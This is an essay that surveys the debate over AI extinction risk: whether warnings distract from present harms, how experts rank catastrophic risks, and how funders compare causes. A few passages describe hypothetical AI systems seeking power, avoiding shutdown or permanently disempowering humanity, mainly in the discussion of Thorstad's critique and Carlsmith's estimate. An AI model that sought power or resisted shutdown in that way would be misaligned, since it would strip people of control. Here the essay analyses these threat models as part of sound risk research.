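The philosopher Huw Price thought *Nature* had been reckless. Price and Connelly responded within weeks in *Nature and the Machines* (2023), and Price developed the argument in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023). It rests on the principle that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Emergency departments follow this principle when they treat many people whose chest pain turns out to be harmless, because a missed heart attack does far more harm than a false alarm.

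Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. The day before the launch, engineers warned that cold weather could make the booster rockets' seals fail, but managers overruled them. NASA's managers had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers thought the real figure was about 1 in 100. Price suggests that, as a very crude upper limit, the risk from a technology that might kill eight billion people should be no higher than the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one per 10 million flights.

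The principle can prove too much. If the acceptable probability shrank in proportion to the number of deaths, matching NASA's target would require a probability of extinction below

$$\frac{7 \times \frac{1}{100{,}000}}{8\text{ billion}} \approx 9 \times 10^{-15}$$

or about 1 in 100 trillion. Nobody could show that a new technology was that safe, so anyone could block one by describing a big enough disaster. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. Price accepts that it is a reasonable worry in general but replies that the probabilities people claim for AI are far from tiny. In one survey that Hoes and Gilardi cite, the median machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as extinction.

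I think this is a good reply to anyone who wants to stop talking about extinction altogether.

A low bar for taking a risk seriously is a weaker reply to Lazar and colleagues, who want extreme risks to be part of the conversation but not to dominate it. It doesn't settle how many hours a legislature should spend on a risk, or whether those hours are taken from work on bias. Price answers that regulators have to deal with both kinds of risk anyway, and that tackling them together wastes less money. From the AI safety side, Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, also argued for discussing present harms.

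### Three experiments with headlines

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the claim about public concern directly. They registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice. The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, that May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

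Participants in three groups each saw five headlines with their opening texts. One group's headlines all presented AI as a catastrophic risk, another's covered its immediate harms, and the third's covered its benefits. A control group saw no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' headlines would differ in content but not in style.

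Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits in up to three ways: whether AI would or could cause them ("capability"), how likely they were within ten years, and how significant their impact would be if they happened. The table gives the effects of the extinction headlines in points. An asterisk marks effects that remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. The correction matters because the three studies had 69 registered hypotheses between them.

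| What people rated | Study 1 (scale 1-5) | Study 2 (scale 1-10) | Study 3 (scale 1-5) | Study 3 (scale 1-10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | +0.28* | – | +0.25* | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | +0.18* | – | +0.12 | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | – | +0.36 | – | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | – | −0.42 | – | +0.11 |

The extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of catastrophe, but not less capable of immediate harm. In the first study, the rating for immediate harm also rose, giving a displacement rate of −0.18/0.28, or about −0.6. In the third study, the rate was about −0.5 on both scales, though the rise for immediate harm was no longer significant after correction. Affect generalisation predicts a negative rate, and the sad newspaper stories in Tversky and Johnson's experiments had a similar effect.

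The −0.42 is the only result that favours the critics, and its corrected P value of 0.051 was just above the usual significance threshold of 0.05. People in the second study who read about extinction rated immediate harms as less serious but, if anything, more likely. Perhaps a biased hiring program seems minor next to the end of humanity. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) makes the related charge that people come to accept present harms as the "inevitable price" of averting a future apocalypse.

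Hoes and Gilardi ran the third study partly to check such results, and found an effect on impact of +0.11. The P value for that effect implies a margin of error of about ±0.3 points, so a fall of 0.42 is very hard to reconcile with that sample. But differences between the two studies might matter. Half of the second study's participants were British, and each person rated one statement of each kind. The third study's participants were American and rated all the statements.

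Participants in the third study rated the impact of existential harm about the same as that of immediate harm, even though existential harm could mean the end of humanity. Many of them may not have taken the question about impact literally, so their ratings are weak evidence for either side.

### What five headlines can't show

The participants read for a few minutes and answered immediately, whereas the critics were objecting to months of coverage. By February 2024, the control group had also lived through a year of extinction warnings. If those warnings had already reduced concern about present harm, they would have done so in every group, and comparing the groups would not reveal it.

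Hearing a long argument about extinction by AI can raise people's estimates of the risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of 89 people at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Their estimates rose after the talk, mostly among newcomers to the subject. However, the audience had chosen to attend. The survey was also about extinction, so it doesn't show whether their concern about other harms changed.

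The experiments also test the idea of a finite pool of worry better than that of a finite pool of attention, because participants rated each kind of harm separately and never had to choose which to read about or act on. Most of the critics, however, were complaining about attention and resources.

The published results also don't cover risks other than AI, so they don't test the *Noema* prediction about climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Hoes and Gilardi asked about the importance of other societal issues and whether people would sign a petition for responsible AI, but their article gives no results for either.

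The experiments didn't test lawmakers or funders either. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, concludes that the results are evidence against a simple distraction effect on individuals but don't show what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulation. Hoes herself says only, in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones.

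### How much news space does extinction take?

Extinction has received too little of the news coverage of AI risk to have displaced much of the rest. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) sorted news articles from around the world by the kind of AI risk they covered. Societal risks accounted for 50.6% and existential risks for 7.24%. Even if every article about existential risk had replaced one about another AI risk, the other risks would have lost only about 7% of their coverage. Counting all articles equally would understate the loss if extinction stories ran on the front page and stories about bias ran further back.

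In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) read 74 opinion pieces about AI published in Swedish newspapers up to October 2023. Short-term risks were central to 31 and long-term risks to 11, while the other 32 had no core argument about risk. Articles about both kinds of risk became more common after ChatGPT's release, but those about short-term risks increased more.

One of the researchers had co-written an opinion piece in the sample, and a colleague classified it. Its Swedish headline means roughly "Scaremongering about AI hides the real problems". Talk of extinction can therefore prompt critics to write about present harm and give editors a reason to print it. A simple count can't separate that effect from the growth in all AI news after ChatGPT.

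These shares may also be out of date. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that people outside the laboratories increasingly take the warnings as a safety alarm. If extinction now takes up much more than 7% of the news, it could displace more of the other stories.

### Searches and followers

Google searches from 2022 and 2023 give a rough measure of attention. Searches for "AI ethics" and "algorithmic bias" were higher after the extinction warnings of spring 2023 than before, and several critics of the technology industry gained Twitter followers faster. Swoboda and colleagues cite such search trends as evidence that the distraction claim is overstated.

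But interest in all aspects of AI was growing that year, so interest in its present harms might have grown even faster without the extinction warnings.

A statistical model that controls for general interest in AI gives more mixed results. For ten of the 14 search terms it covers, the effect of interest in extinction could easily be zero. Among the other four, searches for the linguist Emily Bender rose by 0.4 standard deviations and those for the Algorithmic Justice League by 0.3 when interest in extinction rose by one standard deviation. Searches for copyright fell by 0.3 and those for AI ethics by 0.1.

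Searches clearly rose for a critic and a campaign group but clearly fell for topics. People may have looked up Bender because journalists wanted somebody to argue against the extinction warnings, without becoming more interested in biased algorithms. Follower counts can also rise without more interest in the topic. However, this pattern rests on only four results, and searches for algorithmic bias rose by 0.2, just short of statistical significance. "Copyright" also covers many searches unrelated to AI. The model assumes that no other event affected both kinds of search, which is unlikely in a year with so many new AI products and lawsuits.

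### What lawmakers did

President Biden issued his executive order on AI in October 2023, late in the year that extinction by AI entered mainstream politics. The order dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as more extreme dangers. Members of Congress introduced bills that year on deepfakes, workers' rights and interference in elections. Swoboda and colleagues note that California Governor Gavin Newsom later signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. This is nearly the opposite of what the distraction claim predicts, although introducing a bill takes little of a legislature's time and most bills never become law.

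Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 fits the claim better. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to extinction, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said that other national and international processes were better suited to present harms. Leaving present harms to those processes is sensible only if ministers still have enough time for them after the summit. A House of Lords committee said that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

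*How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) makes the strongest recent case that the distraction worked. Kayser-Bril, head of journalism at the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, argues that AI executives respond to evidence of harm by pointing to a greater danger in the future, much as tobacco executives responded by asking for more research. An official European document from 2021 on AI risks didn't mention societal collapse. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the warning about extinction and praised voluntary rules that AI companies had designed. She later pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act.

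The order of events fits Kayser-Bril's account, but it also fits ordinary lobbying about costs and competitiveness. Fear of extinction seems a strange reason to loosen a law on AI. Showing that it was the reason would require evidence that officials who took extinction more seriously were also more willing to drop protections against present harm.

Parliamentary speeches give a broader measure of lawmakers' attention. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, collected 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. The share mentioning AI or related technologies rose from 1.06% to 1.70%, and the part of that debate concerned with work rose from 18.0% to 33.8%. Multiplying the two gives work-related AI speeches as a share of all speeches:

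$$1.06\% \times 0.180 \approx 0.19\% \qquad\qquad 1.70\% \times 0.338 \approx 0.57\%$$

Debate about AI and work tripled in the years when extinction was becoming a familiar topic. But much of it was not about harm. Of the responses speakers proposed, 55.2% were to encourage or invest in AI, and 21.8% were to regulate or restrict it. Chueri and Törnberg didn't count speeches about extinction, so their figures can't show whether debate about work would have grown even faster without those speeches.

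### Grants for work on present harm

Groups that work on present harm were still raising money after the spring of 2023. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, it gave $1.33 million over three years, an increase from about $114,000 a year to $443,000. Its grants to the Distributed AI Research Institute, which the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru founded, rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. In November 2023, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms, but did not say over how many years.

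This makes an immediate collapse in funding very unlikely, but it is only weak evidence against a slower decline. Foundations can take months to approve a grant, so they may have started considering some of these grants before the extinction warnings. The Ford Foundation also had little reason to move this money into extinction research, because it was funding these groups for their work on discrimination and corporate power. Distraction would be easier to detect among donors or young researchers who were seriously considering both fields.

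### A message can fail without distracting

Extinction also seems to be a poor subject for getting people to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports a message test by the Seismic Foundation and its partners, who want the public to demand action on AI risks. On 20 and 21 October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 Americans about 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, each of which showed four messages and asked which was best and which was worst at getting them to do something, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative.

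Of the themes, jobs came first and children second. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, inequality and mental health did worse, and existential risk came last. It was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, although 18- to 24-year-olds put it fourth. The result for weapons suggests that large-scale catastrophe isn't what puts people off. Trippenbach and colleagues think that extinction by AI is too abstract and that reminders of death make people defensive, but acknowledge they haven't tested these explanations for AI.

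Like a "most important problem" poll, this method is zero-sum. Even someone who would sign a petition after seeing any of the four messages has to call one of them the worst. The ranking shows that extinction messages were weaker than messages about jobs, but not that they had no effect, let alone that they made anyone less willing to act on jobs. To test whether they did, researchers would have to show some people an extinction message and others nothing, then ask everyone to sign a petition about jobs.

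A warning about extinction that leaves people unmoved is unlikely to draw them away from another cause. It may still waste a campaign's money, since money spent on advertisements about extinction can't also be spent on advertisements about jobs, but the public could remain just as concerned about jobs.

Trippenbach and colleagues also found a hint that attention to present harm can spread to extinction. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in August 2025 alongside a much larger surge in searches about AI and suicide, after news coverage of the death of a 16-year-old who had used a chatbot. Searches for "AI regulation", which had been near zero, rose as well. The researchers propose using concern about jobs and children to win safety testing, independent audits and liability rules, which could also reduce the risk of catastrophe. They accept that such a campaign might achieve only age limits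 for chatbots. Their main precedent is environmental policy, in which separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy eventually grew into a shared agenda.

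## How do researchers rank the risks, and does a ranking tell funders where to give?

Funders who are free to choose between causes often start from estimates of how likely each risk is to end humanity. The best-known estimates come from the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020). Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at 1 in 10 for AI whose goals conflict with ours, 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change, and 1 in 1,000,000 for asteroids. He put the total for all risks at 1 in 6, assuming serious efforts to reduce them, and thought it would be about twice as high without those efforts. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* quotes his warning that the numbers are meant only to show the right order of magnitude and are neither objective nor precise.

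Ord reviewed his estimates in *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024. Climate risk had gone down, nuclear risk had gone up, and the risks from pandemics and AI had changed in too many ways to have a clear direction, but no figure had moved far. Climate risk fell partly because countries were emitting less than the worst scenarios assumed, and partly because climate scientists had narrowed the range of likely warming if carbon dioxide doubles, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. Ord points out that people's efforts caused some of the improvement in emissions, while the narrower range was a discovery that extreme warming had been less likely all along. Funders can therefore use only the change in emissions as evidence of whether effort reduces risk.

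### The forecasting tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions over a year or two. From June to October they made forecasts, wrote down their reasons and tried to change each other's minds. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 any time soon, so the organisers rewarded people for predicting what the other participants would say.

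According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert estimated a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster 1%. For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 9%. The two groups differed most over AI. In a summary written with the institute, Hadshar reports that AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI at 3% and superforecasters put it at 0.38%. The table compares the superforecasters' medians with Ord's estimates.

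| Risk | Ord: existential catastrophe within 100 years | Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters: catastrophe by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 0.38% | 2.13% |
| Engineered pandemics | 3.3% | 0.01% | 0.8% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.074% | 4% |
| Climate change | 0.1% | – | – |
| Natural hazards other than pandemics | 0.01% | 0.0043% | 0.05% |

The ranking depends on how bad a disaster has to be to count. Superforecasters thought nuclear war almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but AI five times as likely to kill everyone. Their estimates imply that roughly 18% of AI catastrophes on that scale would end in extinction, compared with under 2% of nuclear ones.

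Ord and the superforecasters give similar ratios between nuclear and natural risks. Hadshar writes that they also agree on AI's ratio to these risks, but Ord considers AI 100 times as dangerous as nuclear war, while the superforecasters consider it 5 times as dangerous. They differ even more, by a factor of roughly 250, about engineered pandemics, which Ord considers 33 times as dangerous as nuclear war and the superforecasters consider about a seventh as dangerous. Definitions explain some of the disagreement, since Ord also counts disasters that people survive without ever recovering, such as permanent rule by AI.

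By contrast, the gap between experts and superforecasters hardly affects the order of AI and nuclear war. Experts put the chance of extinction from nuclear war at 0.55%, so their ratio of AI to nuclear risk is also about 5, although this ratio mixes different groups because the AI figure comes from AI specialists. Participants who gave high estimates for one risk tended to give high estimates for the others too, much like the people in the climate surveys who worry about everything.

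In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, and suggest that people looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought. Events haven't settled the disagreement yet either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 questions that now have answers. Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts 8.6%. But across all the answered questions the groups were about equally accurate, and the accurate forecasters were no more or less worried about the long run than the inaccurate ones.

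Faster AI progress should also raise both groups' estimates without closing the gap between them. In a survey after the tournament, assuming human-level AI by 2070 raised superforecasters' estimate of the risk of extinction by AI from 0.225% to 1%, and experts' estimate from 2% to 6%.

### Later estimates

Newer forecasts mostly rank AI as the greatest risk, but they differ widely on how far it exceeds the others. *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* (2023) lists crowd forecasts from September 2023 that gave AI a 3.39% chance of causing near-extinction by 2100, compared with 0.07% for engineered pathogens, 0.06% for nuclear war and a figure that rounded to zero for climate change. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried participants put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics put it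 at 0.12%.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes a survey from May and June 2026. If AI progress is rapid until 2030, the median expert expects a 10% chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity by 2100, and attributes about two-thirds of all risk on that scale to AI. If progress is slow, those figures fall to 2% and about 30%. AI's estimated share of the risk therefore depends heavily on how fast AI is expected to improve.

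### From a probability to a dollar

A funder also needs to know how much an extra dollar would reduce each risk. Effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, judge causes by their importance, tractability and neglectedness. The mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed definitions that let one multiply the three:

$$\frac{\text{good done}}{\text{extra dollar}} = \underbrace{\frac{\text{good done}}{\text{\% of problem solved}}}_{\text{importance}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\text{\% of problem solved}}{\text{\% rise in resources}}}_{\text{tractability}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\text{\% rise in resources}}{\text{extra dollar}}}_{\text{neglectedness}}$$

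"% of problem solved" and "% rise in resources" each appear once on top and once on the bottom, so they cancel, leaving good done per extra dollar.

Neglectedness matters because of diminishing returns. A common assumption is that each doubling of a budget solves the same share of a problem, so the second million dollars does as much as the next two million. Under that assumption,

$$\text{risk removed per extra dollar} = \frac{p \times t}{S}$$

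where $p$ is the probability of the disaster, $t$ is the percentage of the risk that 1% more money removes, and $S$ is current spending.

Take two invented risks. Risk A has a 1% chance of causing extinction this century, and the world spends $1 billion a year on preventing it. Risk B has a 0.1% chance and gets $20 million a year. For both, 1% more money removes 0.05% of the risk. A donor has another $1 million a year to give:

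$$\text{A: } 0.01 \times 0.05 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000} = \frac{1}{2{,}000{,}000} \qquad\qquad \text{B: } 0.001 \times 0.05 \times \frac{1}{20} = \frac{1}{400{,}000}$$

Risk B is ten times less likely, but the donation reduces the chance of extinction five times as much there, because B has a fiftieth of the money. Different assumptions about B can easily reverse that:

| Assumption about B | Chance of extinction removed, A | Chance of extinction removed, B | Better choice |
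|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 400,000 | B, by 5 times |
| Probability is 1% | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 40,000 | B, by 50 times |
| Probability is 0.01% | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 4 million | A, by 2 times |
| Money works a fifth as well | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 2 million | Equal |
| Probability is 0.01% and money works a fifth as well | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 20 million | A, by 10 times |

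The results in the table range from B being 50 times better than A to A being 10 times better than B, and no single change in the table is larger than the disagreements between real forecasters.

B's advantage in the first row is also temporary. Once donors have raised B's budget to $100 million, an extra dollar is equally effective on either risk. Somebody dividing up the money from scratch would give A ten times as much as B, in proportion to the probabilities. So the risk that deserves the most money may not be the one that should get the next dollar.

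When the tournament's organisers asked how to allocate an extra $10,000, both experts and superforecasters gave AI the largest share. In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked superforecasters to imagine a world that spent nothing on catastrophic risks and to divide $50 billion among those risks. This time the superforecasters put nuclear war first and AI second. Hadshar's explanation is that they thought nuclear war should get more in total but considered AI underfunded at the margin.

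When applied to real donations, the same formula favors different fields depending on which risk estimates are used. Philanthropists give AI safety roughly 15 to 25 times as much as nuclear security. If money works equally well in both fields, Ord's ratio of 100 makes the next dollar 4 to 7 times as useful in AI safety, while the tournament's ratio of 5 makes it 3 to 5 times as useful in nuclear security. Counting the $2.6 billion that Congress provides for non-proliferation makes the next dollar more useful in AI safety on either ratio. It isn't obvious that a donor should count it, since much of that money pays for work a peace charity would never do, such as securing uranium.

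There is far less evidence about $t$ than about spending, and the two may be related, since a field may have little money because nobody has found anything useful to spend it on. The assumption about doublings is least plausible for tiny budgets, where it implies almost unlimited returns. A field with three researchers and no laboratory may achieve nothing until it is several times larger.

### Can anyone estimate the chance of something that has never happened?

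Open Philanthropy, a funder now called Coefficient Giving, wrote in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2014) that it knew of no reliable estimates of the overall size of these risks. Carl Shulman, a researcher it interviewed, warned of a selection effect, because people who think a risk is large are more likely to write about it.

The wording of a question can also change the answer enormously. When the tournament's organisers surveyed the public, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% if people answered in percentages and 1 in 15 million if they answered in odds. An employee of the institute expected the tournament's participants to be less sensitive to wording. That seems likely, but the difference among the public was nearly a millionfold, and even a much smaller one could matter. The participants had also received a list of seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of which were exactly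 5%.

AI researchers disagree widely about the existential risk from AI. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the median answer among 1,321 researchers was 5%, with the middle 90% of answers ranging from 0% to 70%. Kauk put the same question to 241 language models, whose median was 10% and whose answers varied much less. The models probably repeat published figures, so a funder who consults one may wrongly conclude that researchers agree.

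One reply is that a ranking needs only the ratios between estimates, which don't change if an error inflates every estimate by the same factor. The strong correlation between people's answers suggests that some of the error works this way. Risks with very different estimates also stay in the same order despite a lot of error. Ord puts the risk from AI at 100,000 times the risk from asteroids, and only a very strange mistake would reverse that order.

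Open Philanthropy argued that other funders, including governments, have too little incentive to deal with unlikely and uncertain disasters whose harm everyone would share. If so, the uncertainty of these risks is partly a reason to expect that they are neglected. That can justify giving to the whole field, but it doesn't help much with choosing between risks that are all uncertain. *Critical review of The Precipice* argues that the exact probabilities matter even if AI and pandemics clearly deserve more attention than they get. Hadshar lists a forecast by Fodor that puts the chance of extinction by AI at 0.0005%. The superforecasters' figure for nuclear war is about 150 times as high, so on these numbers AI would be the less dangerous of the two.

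### Climate change as a cause of other disasters

Luke Kemp and colleagues argued in *Climate Endgame* (2022) that scientists have badly neglected the worst climate outcomes. They accept that warming might never kill everyone directly, but worry that it could cause famine, conflict and disease, push fragile states towards collapse, and leave humanity less able to recover from another catastrophe. Chi Xu, who worked on the paper, projected that by 2070 extreme heat could affect two nuclear powers and seven of the laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens.

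A ranking by direct risk leaves out most of a threat's effect on other risks, which may not be small. If climate change made all other existential catastrophes just 1% more likely, it would add about 0.17 percentage points to Ord's total of 1 in 6, more than the 0.1% he assigns to climate change.

But work on other causes has indirect benefits too. A war between great powers, for example, could make every other risk worse, so preventing one would help with those risks as well. Climate philanthropy is also already about 20 times as large as AI safety philanthropy. On Ord's figures, even if the indirect effect were ten times larger than the one above, the next dollar would still do more in AI safety, unless money spent on the climate is far more effective. AI safety's advantage is smaller on the superforecasters' much lower figure for AI, and nobody has measured the indirect effect.

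### Whose values?

In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argued that a small and unrepresentative group had tied the study of extinction to its own moral views, above all the view that losing an enormous future population would be the worst part of a catastrophe. They wanted researchers to separate the field from those views, and many more people to have a say in which risks humanity takes.

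These values can change the order. Suppose a donor cares only about people alive at the time, and that any catastrophe short of extinction kills a tenth of them. On the superforecasters' figures, the expected loss is then 0.56% of humanity from AI and 0.47% from nuclear war, so AI's fivefold lead almost disappears. If such catastrophes kill a fifth of humanity, nuclear war ranks first, at 0.86% against 0.73% for AI.

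The tournament also partly supports the complaint about who does the estimating. About 42% of its experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of its superforecasters. But the superforecasters also wanted the largest share of an extra $10,000 to go to AI, so membership of that community can't fully explain AI's high rank. Asking the public would broaden the values behind a ranking, but the public's answers depend heavily on what is in the news and on whether the pollster supplies a list of risks.

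### If the case for AI catastrophe is weaker than it looks

AI's place at the top depends partly on the argument that AI systems will seek power. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that defenders of this argument tend to conflate separate claims. Power would help a system achieve almost any goal, but this doesn't imply that many systems will pursue power, still less that they will pursue enough of it to disempower humanity permanently. Thorstad compares power to money, which is useful for nearly everything people want. Most people still wouldn't rob a bank, even if they could get away with it, because they care about other things too.

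Thorstad finds that neither the informal arguments nor the best-known mathematical ones establish that last claim. The informal arguments rely on examples of systems that learned the wrong goal in training, such as a game-playing agent that collected keys when it should have been opening chests. These are small failures of simple systems. The mathematical arguments show that most ways of assigning values to outcomes would lead an agent to avoid shutdown, but developers don't pick an agent's values at random.

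Some of Thorstad's evidence is weak. Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused for sensible reasons. A chatbot's answer is poor evidence of what a much more capable system would do. Ord grants in his talk that language models have absorbed a vast amount about human values, but says the remaining problem is "making them care".

A reader who agrees even partly with Thorstad would rank the risks differently. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated a 5% chance of catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 by multiplying the probabilities of a series of steps. These include a 40% chance that aligned systems would be much harder to build than misaligned ones, and a 65% chance that misaligned systems would seek power in damaging ways. A reader who halves both probabilities gets a quarter of the risk. Reducing Ord's estimate for AI by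 the same proportion lowers it from 10% to 2.5%, below his estimate for engineered pandemics.

Thorstad infers that such doubts may make work on poverty, global health or climate change relatively more attractive. They may, but showing that an argument fails doesn't show that its conclusion is unlikely. The criticism also doesn't affect dangers that don't need a power-seeking machine, such as people using AI to build a pathogen.

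### When reducing one risk changes another

A simple ranking treats the risks as separate, but work on one often affects another. For example, work to stop language models from helping people engineer pathogens is also pandemic prevention. Better ventilation and germ-killing ultraviolet light would protect against both natural and engineered diseases.

Delaying superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, could lower the risk from AI itself but raise the risk from other dangers. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, starts from the idea that a superintelligence with good goals could protect humanity from nearly all those other dangers. Delay gives researchers more time to get the goals right but leaves people unprotected for longer.

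McAleese distinguishes two kinds of danger. State risks, such as asteroid strikes and nuclear war, build up for as long as humanity remains vulnerable. Step risks come all at once, when people make a dangerous transition such as building the first superintelligence. McAleese guessed that superintelligence would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe if built in 2022, and that each year of safety research would lower this by about 1 percentage point. On Ord's figures, all state risks together add about 0.003 percentage points a year. By these estimates, delaying superintelligence by a year would remove about 300 times as much risk as it added.

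Other new technologies are a more serious cost of waiting. Engineered pandemics and the other man-made risks on Ord's list, including ones nobody has foreseen, add up to about 8% this century:

$$1 - \frac{29}{30} \times \frac{29}{30} \times \frac{49}{50} \approx 0.08$$

McAleese compares this with Ord's 10% for AI and concludes that speeding up superintelligence might reduce total risk if these dangers are larger than AI's, or growing. But spread evenly over a century, they add less than 0.1 percentage points of risk a year, so on these numbers a short delay still removes over ten times as much risk as it adds. The conclusion would change if the dangers were concentrated in the next few years, or if a year of safety research achieved only a twentieth of what McAleese guessed. A delay could also increase the risk from AI itself, because cheaper computer chips might let many more groups build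 a superintelligence, including some that can't afford a safety team.

McAleese favors slowing down all risky technologies together and speeding up the protective ones, an approach that the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls differential technological development. This would avoid trading AI risk for pandemic risk, but it would require a lot of international cooperation, which a war or severe climate change would make harder.

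## How do campaigners set their causes against each other, or beside each other?

Campaigners usually compare causes for the public in words, rather than with the tables of probabilities that donors may consult. Some present their cause as more urgent than a rival. Others present it as equal to a threat people already fear, as linked to such a threat, or as part of a single problem behind several threats. Campaigners who claim greater urgency are asking people to move their attention from one cause to another. With the other approaches, both causes could gain.

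### Beside pandemics and nuclear war

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a warning that brought the dispute over AI's present and future harms to a wide audience. In a single 22-word sentence, the Center called on the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Hundreds of AI researchers signed it, along with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

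The centre explained that people found it hard to voice concern about AI's most severe risks, and that it wanted to open up discussion and show how many experts shared the concern. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, told the *New York Times* that a long list of proposals would have diluted the message. In 2023 many people knew extinction by AI only from films. The comparison with nuclear weapons and disease was presumably also meant to suggest that AI deserved the kind of treaties, agencies and budgets that governments already had for those risks.

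The strength of this claim of equality depends on how readers interpret "alongside". Rethink Priorities points out that the sentence could mean that AI is as important as the other risks, that it is in roughly the same class, or merely that it belongs somewhere in the world's portfolio of risks. Someone who accepts Ord's figures, on which AI is 100 times as dangerous as nuclear war, could sign it despite thinking it greatly understates the risk from AI. Someone who thinks AI is the smallest of the three risks could sign it too. This makes signatures easy to collect, but readers can learn little from them about how the signers rank the risks.

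The sentence doesn't name climate change, although "such as" leaves room for it. The centre may have wanted examples that could kill many people quickly, or preferred to avoid a subject that divides American voters by party. The prominent climate campaigner Bill McKibben, whose 1989 book *The End of Nature* introduced many readers to global warming, still signed the statement. He told the Associated Press that, after the world had failed to heed early warnings about the climate, it would be smart to think AI through in time.

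### Why some people disagreed

Most Americans polled agreed with the statement. In Rethink Priorities' first survey, 59% agreed and 26% disagreed. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* cites a July 2023 YouGov poll in which 70% of American voters agreed, and a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates in which only about 40% did.

Rethink Priorities then showed the statement to a new sample and asked people to explain their answers. This time 31.2% disagreed, and the researchers sorted their comments by theme. (A comment could fit several themes or none.)

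| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will keep AI under control | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI isn't capable of causing such harm | 5.0% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |

The top row amounts to about 11% of everyone surveyed. Many of these people objected to the comparison itself. One called it a little extreme to compare AI with nuclear war, and another wrote, "It's not nuclear war bad". Others brought up climate change, which the sentence hadn't mentioned. Younger people who disagreed were more likely than older ones to say that other priorities mattered more (43.3% against 27.8%).

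The researchers raise the possibility that comparing AI with other major threats provokes a backlash, but say their data don't show that it does. Everyone read the same sentence, so the data can't show whether agreement would have been higher or lower if it hadn't mentioned pandemics and nuclear war. The researchers also didn't classify the comments of people who agreed. The table therefore leaves out anyone who took AI seriously because of the mention of nuclear war, and the comparison could have persuaded more people than it put off.

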